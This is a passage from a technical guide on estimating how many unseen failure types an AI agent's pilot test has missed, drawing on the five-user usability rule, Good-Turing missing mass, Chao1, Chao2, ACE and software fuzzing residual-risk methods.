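Here N is the total number of problems, and λ is the probability that one person reveals the average problem (not the λ used above). This is the detection formula with people in place of runs and a single λ in place of a separate p for each problem. The average λ was 0.31, so five people would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the problems. This became the popular rule that five users find 85% of the problems.

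For a medium-large project, Nielsen and Landauer assumed $3,000 in fixed costs, $1,000 per participant and a benefit of $15,000 for each problem found. Under these assumptions, testing was worthwhile with up to 15 participants, but the ratio of benefits to costs peaked at about three. They preferred small tests because developers would fix the problems and test the new design again, and the fixes could introduce new problems.

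The value of λ also varied widely. It was 0.12 for an office software suite. For one telephone banking system, it was 0.21 when non-specialists inspected the design, 0.38 when usability specialists did, and 0.58 when the specialists also knew that kind of interface. The system was the same each time, so the difference came from the inspectors. A team that replaces its agent's grader will probably see a similar change in what it finds in its pilot.

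#### Why small samples overstate the discovery rate

If a team estimates λ from its first few participants to predict the rest, the estimate is always too high and makes the test look more complete than it is, as the usability researchers Hertzum and Jacobsen showed in 2001. With three participants, every problem on the list has affected at least one of them, so no problem can have an observed frequency below 33%. Problems that affected nobody are not on the list and cannot lower the average. Hertzum and Jacobsen's result led James Lewis to publish a correction the same year.

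MeasuringU's *Improving the Prediction of the Number of Usability Problems* (2020) shows the effect on Virzi's calendar data. Three randomly chosen participants found 25 problems, with an average observed frequency of 0.59. The formula then gives a discovery rate of 93%, which implies a total of 25/0.93, or about 27 problems. The full study found 40 problems, with an average frequency of 0.36.

Lewis's correction takes the mean of two reduced estimates. In this example, with n = 3 and 11 of the 25 problems seen only once, they are:

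- (0.59 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/3) = 0.17, which removes the floor of 1/n and usually goes too low.
- 0.59 / (1 + 11/25) = 0.41, a Good-Turing adjustment that usually stays too high.

Their mean is 0.29, which lowers the predicted discovery rate to 64% and raises the predicted total to 39, close to the true 40. The adjustment in the second line divides the singletons by the number of problems found, whereas the Good-Turing estimate of missing mass divides them by the number of runs. The correction has no deep theoretical justification. According to *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* (Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues, 2020), Lewis arrived at it by trying adjustments on existing usability data, and nobody knows whether its remaining error tends to be upward or downward.

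#### The critics

Later tests with more people showed that five participants can miss many of the problems. Spool and Schroeder had 49 people look for and buy a product on shopping websites. According to *Usability testing* (2010), a review of the method, the first five participants revealed only 35% of the problems, and serious obstacles to a purchase appeared only with the 13th and 15th. Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. Even where groups of five find 85% of the problems on average, a developer who runs one test may get a group that finds far fewer.

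Researchers kept using the rule after these results. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, examined 50 publications from 2001 to 2009 that cited Nielsen and Landauer and found that 31 had simply adopted the rule. It has also spread to health research. *ENHANCE (Tailored Intervention for Brain Health and Cognitive Enrichment for Cognitive Health)*, a study of an app for dementia prevention, planned its final test with 10 participants, expecting them to find about 95% of the major problems.

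Martin Schmettow, whose 2012 critique Borsci and colleagues discuss, objected to using a single λ because he found that the frequencies of usability problems usually differ too much for one value to describe them. He built a model that gives each problem its own frequency, but cautioned that it was unclear how well real data sets met the model's assumptions.

The formula also applies to agents, but the 31% figure does not. Participants in a usability test usually attempt the same few tasks on the same screens, so many of them hit the same obstacle. Customers bring an agent thousands of different requests, and many failure types affect 1% of runs or fewer. Five runs have about a 5% chance of showing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

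A team also can't assume that the worst failures will appear first. Virzi found that severe usability problems were much more likely to surface than minor ones, but the late discoveries in the shopping study are evidence against this. MeasuringU gives the example of the "butterfly" ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, a problem with a frequency of 10%. It was harder to detect than a typical usability problem, and a test would have needed 22 people for a 90% chance of seeing it. In an agent, a serious failure such as a misdirected refund has no obvious reason to occur as often as a minor one such as a clumsy greeting.

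### Why an average frequency hides the rare types

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems were easier to find than others. They justified using a single λ with a property of Poisson processes, which describe events that occur independently at a steady rate. If one problem turns up at rate A and another at rate B, the two together turn up at rate A + B. This holds for the total number of sightings, including repeats, but not for the number of different problems found, because each problem counts only once. The frequent problems are soon found, and the remaining discoveries depend on the rare ones.

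Suppose an agent has ten failure types, five that each occur in 5% of runs and five that each occur in 0.1%. Their average frequency is 2.55%.

| Runs | Share of types found, predicted from the average | Share of types found, actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% | 41% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The actual curve rises quickly to about half and then flattens. A team using the average frequency would expect to find 95% of the types after 116 runs, but it would need about 2,300. By Jensen's inequality, using the average overestimates how quickly types are found whenever their frequencies differ.

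A team that estimates the average frequency from its own pilot also introduces small-sample error. In the company's pilot, 46 failed runs spread over 12 types and 400 runs give an average frequency of 46/(12 × 400), or 0.96%. With that average, the formula implies that the pilot found 98% of all types and that about 12.3 exist. Lewis's correction lowers the estimated share found to 94%, which still leaves less than one type unseen.

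The company's counts don't fit a single frequency for all failure types. If every type had a frequency of 0.96%, about one type should have appeared exactly once, and a type appearing 14 times would be extremely unlikely. In fact, four types appeared exactly once, and the most common appeared 14 times. Nielsen and Landauer's office suite data has the same pattern. Their curve fitted the data closely and put the total at 166 problems, of which 15 people had found 145. With λ at 0.12, about 50 problems should have appeared exactly once, but 76 did. A close fit to the first 15 participants therefore doesn't guarantee that the curve correctly predicts what the next 50 would find.

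*PROBE* (2026) found much the same with AI agents that search software for bugs. It counted findings the agents reported, not the agents' own failures, but the counting problem is the same. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, reported 7,472 distinct findings over ten runs. A statistical model that gave every finding the same 35% chance of being reported in each run estimated a total of 7,577, which would leave only about 105 unreported. That model fitted the counts very badly, with a misfit score of 14.9, compared with 0.23 for a model that let the probability vary. Even the second model failed a formal test. The model that matched the pattern best had no fixed total and allowed the agent to keep rediscovering a core of common findings while new rare ones continued to appear.

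A pilot can therefore show how fast discovery is slowing, but a team should not use a curve based on one average to estimate how much remains to be found. MeasuringU recommends Lewis's later advice to choose a target p in advance instead of estimating one. For example, 400 runs have at least a 95% chance of showing any given type with a frequency of 0.75% or more, however common the other types are, whereas the claim that 400 runs find 98% of the types depends on frequencies that nobody knows.

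Running enough tests to see failures of a target frequency does not limit the combined frequency of all rarer types. Suppose the company's 11.5% failure rate came from 100,000 different failure types, each about one in a million. A pilot of 3,000 runs would meet the requirement for a 1-in-1,000 failure. It would show about 345 failures, nearly all of different types, and almost every failure after release would be of a type the team had not seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that, without assumptions about the frequencies, the only upper limit a team can set before testing on the chance of a new failure type is 100%, so a useful limit has to depend on the pilot's results.

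## Estimating the chance that the next run shows a new failure type

After a pilot, a team can estimate the missing mass without assuming anything about the frequencies of the types it has not seen. It needs only the number of runs and the number of failure types that appeared exactly once. If many types appeared once, there are probably others of similar rarity that happened not to appear. If every type appeared many times, few such types are likely to remain. The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this:

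estimated missing mass = f1 / n

The company's pilot had four singletons in 400 runs, so the estimate is 1.0%. At 50,000 production runs a month, about 500 would show a failure type that is not on the company's list.

### Why singletons measure what is missing

Suppose the company sets aside one of its 400 runs as the next production run and treats the other 399 as the pilot. The run it set aside shows a new failure type only if that type is a singleton, meaning no other run shows it. If the company repeats this with each run in turn, it finds a new type in 4 of 400 trials. Hsu shows that the Good-Turing estimate is identical to this leave-one-out procedure. Because each trial uses a pilot of 399 runs, f1/n is exactly right on average for a pilot of that size and very slightly too high for the full 400.

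The same result follows from averages. A type with frequency p is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and when it is absent it adds p to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n runs could be the one that shows it. Adding over all types and dividing the expected number of singletons by n gives:

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

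expected f1 / n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare types. For common types, both terms are close to zero. The two sums differ by roughly f2 divided by the number of pairs of runs, which is 3/79,800, or 0.004 percentage points, in the company's pilot.

For the earlier agent with five failure types at 5% and five at 0.1%, both sums come to 0.34% after 400 runs. For the earlier agent whose failures came from 100,000 types of about one in a million each, nearly all 46 failed runs would show different types, so the estimate would be about 11.5%. That is about right, since almost every future failure would be new.

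### What to count

The n in the formula includes the successful runs. In the leave-one-out argument, success is a category that occurred 354 times in the pilot, so a successful run never counts as new. A team that stores only its failed runs may divide by 46 instead and get 8.7%. This figure is also valid, but it is the chance that the next failure, rather than the next run, is of a new type. The two figures are consistent, because 8.7% of the 5,750 failures the company would expect each month is again 500.

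#### Runs with several failure types

If one run can show several failure types, f1/n estimates the average number of new types per run rather than the probability that the next run shows a new type. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, studied this problem in software testing, where one test passes through many parts of a program. In their illustration, the 100th test is the first to enter a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. The number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021 and f1/n rises to 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

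They estimate the chance that the next test shows anything new with a method by Ma and Chao, which counts the tests containing at least one singleton and divides by the total number of tests. In the illustration, three of the 100 tests contain one, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the version they used had a median error one-fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate.

Agents make similar chains of errors. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record may quote the wrong order, change the wrong address and refund the wrong card. Suppose the company had allowed several labels per run, and two of its four singletons had come from the same run. It should still expect about one new type per 100 runs, but the chance that a given run shows any new type would be 3/400, or 0.75%.

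Husain and Shankar, who teach developers to evaluate AI applications, advise beginners in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025) to note only the first failure in each trace, since early errors cause later ones. Each failed run then gets one label, so f1/n is a probability again, but it covers only failure types that occur first in a run.

#### Repeated tasks

If the pilot repeats tasks, the team should leave out a whole task at a time. A failure type that appears four times, always on the same task, is not a singleton, but a pilot without that task would have missed it. The adjusted estimate is the number of failed runs whose type appears on no other task, divided by n. Suppose the company had run 80 tasks five times each, and each type it saw four times or fewer had appeared on only one task. Those types account for 17 failed runs, so the estimate would be 17/400, or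 4.25%, instead of 1.0%.

### How far off the estimate can be

Four singletons are a small number on which to base a forecast, and another pilot of 400 runs could easily have produced two or seven. Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*, proved that in large samples the error of the estimate follows a bell curve whose width the team can calculate from its own data. Zhang (2024), in *A Multivariate Normal Law for Turing’s Formulae*, gives a version with the standard error:

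standard error = √(f1 + 2 × f2) / n

This comes from each failure type's contribution to the error, which is the estimate minus the true missing mass. A type seen once contributes 1/n, an unseen type with probability p per run contributes −p, and a type seen more than once contributes nothing. These contributions average out to almost zero, and their squares add up to f1/n² for the singletons plus the sum of p² over the unseen types. The sum over unseen types is unknown, but on average it is about 2 × f2/n², so the doubletons can be used to estimate it.

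For the company, the standard error is √10/400, or 0.79 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from below zero to about 2.5%, so the true number of runs a month could be nearly 1,300 rather than the estimated 500. A one-sided 95% upper bound uses a multiplier of 1.645, which gives 2.3%.

With so few singletons, the approximation is rough enough that the interval extends below zero. Zhang's proof also requires the expected number of singletons or doubletons to keep growing as the sample grows. That holds when the rare types form a long tail, but not when an agent has a short, fixed list of failure types. Zhang and Huang (2008) showed in *A sufficient normality condition for Turing's formula* that Esty's version fails for any fixed set of frequencies.

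A rougher calculation doesn't use the bell curve. The number of singletons varies from pilot to pilot approximately like a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events. If pilots like this one averaged 9.2 singletons, only 5% of them would have four or fewer. Dividing 9.2 by 400 gives an upper bound of 2.3%, the same as before. Strictly, this bounds the average missing mass after pilots of this size, and the missing mass after any one pilot will differ somewhat.

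Some mathematical guarantees hold for any sample size and any set of frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote one that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. They use it because their theory links a language model's rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. With probability at least 1 − γ:

difference between f1/n and the missing mass ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

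At n = 400 and 95% confidence, this margin is 25.6 percentage points, so the company would learn only that the missing mass is below 26.6%. It already has a tighter limit of 14.5%, the upper bound on its overall failure rate, which includes new failure types. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 runs. The bound is this loose because it has to hold even when every run could show a different type, whereas 354 of the company's 400 pilot runs succeeded.

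### When no failure type appears exactly once

If f1 is zero, the estimate is zero, and if f2 is zero too, so is the standard error. The pilot may still have missed failure types. Suppose an agent has several common failure types and ten rare ones, each with a frequency of 0.05%. Together the rare ones affect 0.5% of runs, or 250 a month. A pilot of 400 runs has a 13% chance of missing all ten, and it would then probably have no singletons.

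The Poisson calculation still works when a pilot of 400 runs has no singletons. If the average number of singletons were 3.0, about 5% of pilots would have none, so the upper bound on the chance that the next run shows a new failure type is 3/400, or 0.75%. This is the rule of three applied to singletons instead of failures.

A zero can also come from a codebook that merges or leaves out one-off failures.

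### Better estimators

Statisticians have tried to improve on the Good-Turing estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, showed that the expected missing mass equals a long alternating sum:

f1/n − f2/C(n, 2) + f3/C(n, 3) − …

Here each f stands for its average over many pilots, and the leftover error shrinks exponentially as n grows. The Good-Turing estimate uses only the first term. Using the whole sum removes nearly all of the bias, but the result varies so much from sample to sample that Lee and Böhme consider it impractical. In the company's pilot, bias also matters less than sampling error, which is about 200 times the size of the second term.

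They therefore wrote a program that searches for the formula with the smallest expected squared error for a given sample. Its formulas had about 80% of Good-Turing's squared error and beat Good-Turing in over 93% of trials when there were at least as many samples as categories. That makes the typical error about 11% smaller, which would reduce the company's 0.79 percentage points to about 0.70. The search estimates the unknown frequencies using Good-Turing and Chao's estimate of the number of unseen types. The gain is small for a pilot, so a team would do better to put the effort into more runs.

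How much Good-Turing helps also depends on how the frequencies of rare types are distributed. In *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, Ohannessian and Dahleh compared it with rules that ignore the data, such as always guessing 1/n. They define F(x) as the combined frequency of all types whose individual frequency is x or less. If F(x) shrinks like x^ρ as x approaches zero, the expected missing mass shrinks roughly like 1/n^ρ.

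When ρ is above 1, as it is for any finite list of failure types, the probabilities of rarer types fall quickly, and in large samples the guess 1/n matches the performance guarantees of Good-Turing. When ρ is below 1, the distribution has a heavy tail, and no fixed guess works for all such distributions. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i², ρ is 1/2, and a team needs four times as many runs to halve the missing mass.

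These results describe what happens as n grows very large. At 400 runs, an agent with a finite but long list of types can look just like one with a heavy tail. For the company, the fixed guess would be 0.25%, a quarter of the Good-Turing estimate, so using the data makes a difference at this size.

### Reading traces until nothing new appears

Many teams decide by feel when to stop, reading traces until they learn nothing new. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend a more careful version of this: review at least 100 varied traces, annotate at least the first 30 by hand, and continue for as long as new traces reveal new failure types or change existing ones. They call the stopping point theoretical saturation, a term from qualitative research.

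The rule suits its purpose of deciding which automatic checks to build, because common failures matter most for that. But meeting the rule is weak evidence that few failure types remain unseen, because a type that occurs in 1% of traces has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 traces.

Reading 30 more traces without finding a new failure type also leaves much uncertainty about the missing mass, the chance that the next run shows a new type. If that chance were 9.5%, a team would find no new types in 30 traces 5% of the time, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the missing mass is therefore about 9.5%, or nearly 5,000 runs a month. If the missing mass were 3%, the same result would occur 40% of the time.

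Even the 10% applies only if the team chose those 30 traces in advance. A team that keeps reading until it finds 30 in a row with no new failure type will eventually do so by luck. If each run kept a 5% chance of showing a new type, because the unseen types were numerous and individually very rare, the team would stop after 73 traces on average.

The table shows what the company would have missed, on average, if it had read its 400 pilot runs in random order and stopped early.

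| Runs read | Failure types found | Singletons | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| 200 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.1% |
| 400 | 12 | 4 | 1.0% |

After 100 runs, the company would have found only about half the failure types it eventually found, but there would still have been roughly a one in three chance that the next 30 runs showed nothing new. The company could have seen from the Good-Turing estimate at that point, 3.6%, that more types probably remained. The number of singletons hardly changes after 100 runs, so the estimate falls mainly because the number of runs grows.

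Husain and Shankar suggest that, after the first 30 traces, a coding agent search the remaining ones for failures similar to those already described, with a person accepting or rejecting each suggestion. This finds more examples of known types quickly, but the person then reads a non-random sample, with more known types and probably fewer new ones, so saturation arrives early. The initial pool is not random either, because it is chosen to cover different users and workflows. A team can build its codebook this way, but it should calculate f1/n from a separate random sample in which a grader has checked every run.

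### A stopping rule with a target

Lee and Böhme point out that a team labelling data can stop when the missing mass falls below a threshold. To apply this to a pilot, the company decides what share of production runs with unseen failure types it would accept. It then grades randomly drawn runs, counts the singletons, and stops only if the upper bound on the missing mass, not just the estimate, is below that share. The bounds below use the Poisson calculation.

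| Singletons | Upper bound after 400 runs | Runs needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 475 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 630 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 916 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 1,315 |

The company can stop now if its target is 2.5%, but a target of 1% requires about 916 runs, provided the number of singletons stays at four. Further runs may turn singletons into doubletons and add new singletons, so the company has to recalculate as it does more runs.

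A company that recalculates the bound after every run and stops the first time it passes can be misled by a quiet stretch, and will stop too early more than 5% of the time. It should fix a few checkpoints in advance, say at 400, 800 and 1,200 runs, and divide the 5% error allowance among them. With three checkpoints and four singletons, the 9.2 in the calculation becomes about 10.9, and the bound reaches 1% at about 1,090 runs.

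The target limits how often new failure types appear, but not how much harm they do. An unseen type that occurs in 0.01% of runs could be a data disclosure, and it would hardly affect the missing mass.

### The same estimate in software testing

Software testers have used the Good-Turing estimate for a similar purpose since at least 2018. They use it in fuzzing, where a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes and other errors. If the fuzzer runs for a week without finding anything, the tester has to decide whether that is reassuring.

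*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as the ecologist's problem of estimating unseen species. Each input is an animal, and the program's behaviour on it, such as the path it takes through the code, is its species. The estimate bounds the risk of an error even if the fuzzer has found none. A path that ends in an error counts as a different species from the same path without one, so if no input has caused an error, every species with an error is still unseen. The chance that the next input causes an error therefore cannot exceed the missing mass, which is the chance that the input shows an unseen species. If 20 paths appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the estimated chance of an error on the next input is at most 20 in a million.

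Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

A team testing an agent could do the same by treating each run's sequence of tool calls as its species. The bound is useful only if sequences repeat. Agents may take so many different routes that nearly every run is a singleton, which would put the bound close to 100%. Broader categories, such as the set of tools the agent used, would lower it. For a specific failure that never occurred, the rule of three is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound.

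In a follow-up, Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting a company whose fuzzer is part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what remaining risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided from experience. He proposes measurable thresholds instead, along with a formula that predicts the estimate after m more tests:

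predicted missing mass = (f1/n) × (n × f0 / (n × f0 + f1))ᵐ⁺¹

Here f0 is the estimated number of unseen types. Chao's method estimates it at 2.7 for the company's pilot, and the formula predicts that another 400 runs would cut the missing mass from 1.0% to 0.22%. This prediction is optimistic because Chao's method gives the lowest plausible number of unseen types. With ten unseen types, the prediction is 0.67%. The company should use the formula to plan further runs, and then estimate the missing mass from the singletons observed once those runs are done.

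Böhme also notes that the guarantee covers only errors the detector can recognise, and the same limit applies to a grader that misses some failures. The method allows for random variation in a program's behaviour, but tests that change the system's state for later tests are a problem because the results are no longer independent. He suggests restoring the same state before each test. An agent team can do this by resetting the test database between runs, so that a refund in one run does not change what the agent finds in the next.

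#### When the tester learns from its results

Many fuzzers create new inputs by modifying earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. This makes them better at finding errors, but it breaks the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the test, so an estimate based on all the inputs so far partly reflects the period when that chance was lower. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and develop two new classes of estimators to deal with it.

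*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) considers stopping a fuzzer when its discovery rate falls below a threshold, such as ten new program branches per 15 minutes. It treats adaptive bias as the main statistical challenge in predicting the discovery rate. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that this bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

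The equivalent for agents is a person or language model that writes each new test request after seeing which earlier ones made the agent fail. Singletons from these runs reflect what the tester will find next, not what customers will encounter, so the company should exclude the runs from both f1 and n.

### Finer categories and Blind-Spot Mass

In the earlier example, different codebooks gave estimates from 0.25% to 1.75% for the same 400 runs, and researchers have found the same effect elsewhere. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how much of a system's working environment its data cover too thinly, defined as the total probability of all situations that appear in the data fewer than τ times. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass.

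They applied it to wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. They took 1,533 five-second recordings of two people from a public dataset. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The under-sampled share rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With still finer categories, on a different set of sensor recordings, about 95% of the probability was in situations that appeared fewer than five times. They found the same share for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they conclude that thin coverage is a general property of deployed systems. The two matching figures support that only weakly, because the share depends on how finely the researchers divide the data.

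Pal and colleagues present this as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated their results with plug-in frequencies, taking each situation's share of the sample as its probability. This gives any unseen situation a probability of zero, so the plug-in missing mass is always zero. For a higher threshold τ, Good-Turing also counts the observations in categories that appear exactly τ times, which the plug-in method leaves out.

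| Threshold τ | Plug-in share | Good-Turing share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.25% |

The plug-in share at each threshold equals the Good-Turing share at the threshold below it, so the plug-in method understates how thin the coverage is. A Good-Turing calculation would therefore leave the 95% figures for the company's pilot unchanged or raise them. The error is most serious for a pilot team at τ = 1, where the plug-in method would imply that no failure types remain unseen.

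## Estimating how many failure types remain unseen

The Good-Turing estimate of 1.0% implies that about 500 of the company's 50,000 monthly runs will show a failure type that did not appear in the pilot. Those failures could come from three unseen types or three hundred. The number of unseen types matters for planning because each type needs its own diagnosis and usually its own fix and automatic check, but it is much harder to estimate than the missing mass.

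### Why the data set no upper limit

Suppose the agent also has a million failure types that each occur once in 10 billion runs. Together they affect 1 run in 10,000, so a pilot of 400 runs has a 96% chance of showing none of them and producing the same counts as if they didn't exist. They add only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass.

I. J. Good, who published Turing's method, doubted that anyone could usually estimate more than a lower bound on the number of species (here, failure types), because there is nearly always a good chance that very many extremely rare ones exist. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) quotes him and proves a formal version of his remark. It shows that a method that guarantees 95% confidence for every possible population must often give infinity as its upper limit, though useful lower limits exist.

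A team can get a finite upper limit on the number of unseen failure types by assuming a minimum frequency for every type. The company's 95% upper bound on the missing mass was 2.3%. If every type occurs in at least 1 run in 1,000, there are at most 23 unseen types. If the minimum is 1 run in 10,000, the limit is 230. The company cannot tell from the pilot data which assumption is right.

### Chao1

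The statistician Anne Chao published the most widely used lower bound in 1984. The idea behind it is to divide the missing mass by the frequency of a typical unseen type. That frequency is unknown, but another of Turing's formulas estimates the typical frequency of a type seen once, which is 2 × f2 / (n × f1). For the company this is 6/1,600, or 0.375%. Unseen types are on average at least as rare as singletons, so dividing by 0.375% gives a number that is probably too low:

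unseen types ≥ (f1 / n) / (2 × f2 / (n × f1)) = f1² / (2 × f2)

The result for the company is 16/6, or about 2.7. The number of runs cancels out, so a team that stored only its failed runs can still use this formula.

Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020) give a short proof in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*. Let λ = n × p be the average number of times that a type appears in a pilot. For a rare type, the chance of no appearance is about e^(−λ), of one appearance λ × e^(−λ), and of two λ² × e^(−λ) / 2. Adding each chance over all types gives the average counts:

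expected f0 = Σ e^(−λ)

expected f1 = Σ λ × e^(−λ)

expected f2 = ½ × Σ λ² × e^(−λ)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers a and b: (Σ ab)² ≤ Σ a² × Σ b². Let a be e^(−λ/2) and b be λ × e^(−λ/2) for each type. Then Σ ab is the expected f1, Σ a² is the expected f0, and Σ b² is twice the expected f2. Therefore:

(expected f1)² ≤ expected f0 × 2 × expected f2

Dividing by the last two factors gives the lower bound on f0, and Chao1 replaces the unknown averages with the observed counts:

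Chao1 total = types seen + f1² / (2 × f2)

The company's total is 12 + 2.7 = 14.7 types. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* notes that the two sides of the inequality are equal when all types have the same frequency. The more the frequencies differ, the more Chao1 tends to underestimate the total. In a genetics example from Mao and Lindsay, 2,586 sequenced fragments came from 1,825 different genes. Of these genes, 1,434 appeared once and 253 twice, so Chao1 gives a total of about 5,890. A second lower bound, which also uses the genes that appeared three and four times, gives about 7,390. Extending the bound to higher counts reduces the underestimate further but makes the estimate more variable.

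#### The corrected form

Chao1 has f2 in the denominator, so it is undefined when no type appeared exactly twice and tends to be too high when f2 is small. A corrected form avoids both problems:

corrected total = types seen + f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 × (f2 + 1))

For the company, this form gives 12 + 12/8 = 13.5 failure types. *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators* (Chao, Colwell and colleagues, 2009) uses it only when f2 is zero, but for a pilot with a few singletons it is the safer choice whatever f2 is.

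The inequality holds on average over many pilots, so the estimate from any one pilot can be higher than the true number. If f1 and f2 vary like Poisson counts, the company's estimate of 2.7 has a standard error of about 3. The table shows how much small changes in f1 and f2 affect the estimate.

| Version of the pilot | f1 | f2 | Unseen types, Chao1 | Unseen types, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
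| As graded | 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| One singleton occurs once more | 3 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| One doubleton occurs once less | 5 | 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| One singleton is a false alarm | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Finer codebook | 7 | 5 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Coarser codebook | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rows two to four each change a single run out of 400, and the last two change none.

Rajaraman and colleagues calculated the worst-case error, assuming that no type is rarer than a known minimum frequency. If that minimum is 1 in 1,000, Chao's method is guaranteed to clearly beat counting only the seen types once there are about 1,000 runs. With far fewer runs, the guaranteed advantage almost disappears. In their simulations with up to 10,000 types, Chao's estimate was closer to the truth than the plain count for all four frequency patterns tested. A newer method, which needs the minimum frequency as an input, did better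 still except when all types were equally common.

### Chao2 for runs that show several types

Chao1 treats each sighting as a separate random draw. That fails when one run can show several types, or the same type several times. Chao2 counts the runs in which a type appeared instead of its sightings:

Chao2 total = types seen + (1 − 1/n) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

Here Q1 is the number of types that appeared in exactly one run, and Q2 the number that appeared in exactly two. Suppose one of the company's failure types, "refund issued to the wrong account", appeared in only one run, but the agent issued two wrong refunds in that run. Counting refunds instead of runs would move this type from Q1 to Q2 and lower the estimate from 2.7 unseen types to 1.1.

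Ecologists need Chao2 because they sample animals and plants in traps and plots, where individuals of one species clump together. Chao and colleagues tested how much clumping matters with a census of 299 tree species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Estimates from five random plots of 25 by 25 metres averaged 175.5 species with Chao2 and 175.2 with Chao1, which treated every tree as an independent draw. Clumping made almost no difference there, and both estimates were far below the 299 species in the census.

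Repeated test tasks can make a much larger difference. In the earlier variant of the pilot, with 80 tasks run five times each, nine failure types each appeared on only one task. Chao2 should use the task as its unit, so n is 80 and Q1 is 9. If only one type appeared on exactly two tasks, Chao2 gives 40 unseen types, and its corrected form gives 18. Neither figure is precise, but both are far above the 2.7 the company would get by treating its 400 runs as independent.

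#### Two graders as two samples

The same arithmetic can estimate how many failures the graders missed. Suppose two people independently grade all 400 runs. One flags 46 failed runs, the other flags 44, and 40 of these are the same runs. The first grader therefore caught 40 of the second's 44, or 91%. If the first grader catches 91% of all failures, there are 46/0.91, or about 50.6, failed runs. Together the graders flagged 50, so they probably missed about 0.6.

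Ecologists call this capture-recapture because they estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two samples, Chao2 becomes Q1²/(4 × Q2), which equals the capture-recapture estimate when each grader finds the same number of failures that the other misses.

Eick and colleagues applied the method to software in 1992, for inspections in which several people read the same document and list its defects. Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the method on real inspections in 2000. When there were too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low, partly because some defects are hard for everyone to see. If both graders read only the conversation, they will miss a wrong refund that leaves no trace there, and their close agreement will make the grading look more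 complete than it is.

### ACE and the jackknife

The abundance-based coverage estimator, ACE, uses more of the data than Chao1 does. It separates types seen ten times or fewer from the common ones and estimates how much of the rare group the sample has covered. It then adds a correction for how unevenly the rare types occur. The company's pilot has 11 rare types, which account for 32 failed runs:

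- The coverage of the rare group is 1 − 4/32 = 0.875.
- Dividing the 11 rare types by 0.875 gives 12.6.
- The correction for uneven frequencies adds 2.7.
- The one common type adds 1, so the total is 16.3.

Ecologists often report ACE alongside Chao1, as in *Spatiotemporal distribution, abundance, diversity and risk of human exposure*, a survey of sand flies in Belize. ACE suits pilots with dozens of failure types, where the numbers of types seen three to ten times are informative, but in a pilot with 12 types it mostly adds noise.

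CRAN's *richness estimation*, a guide to statistical software, also describes the jackknife, which extrapolates from how the number of types would fall if the team deleted one run at a time. Its simplest version adds roughly one unseen type per singleton, bringing the company's estimated total to 16. The four methods put the total between 13.5 and 16.3. That range reflects differences in method and is not a confidence interval, so the true number could easily be higher.

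### How many more runs would find most of the types

Chao and colleagues turned Chao1 into a planning formula. They treat every unseen type as having the typical frequency of a singleton, 2 × f2 / (n × f1). After m more runs, the number of types still unseen is about:

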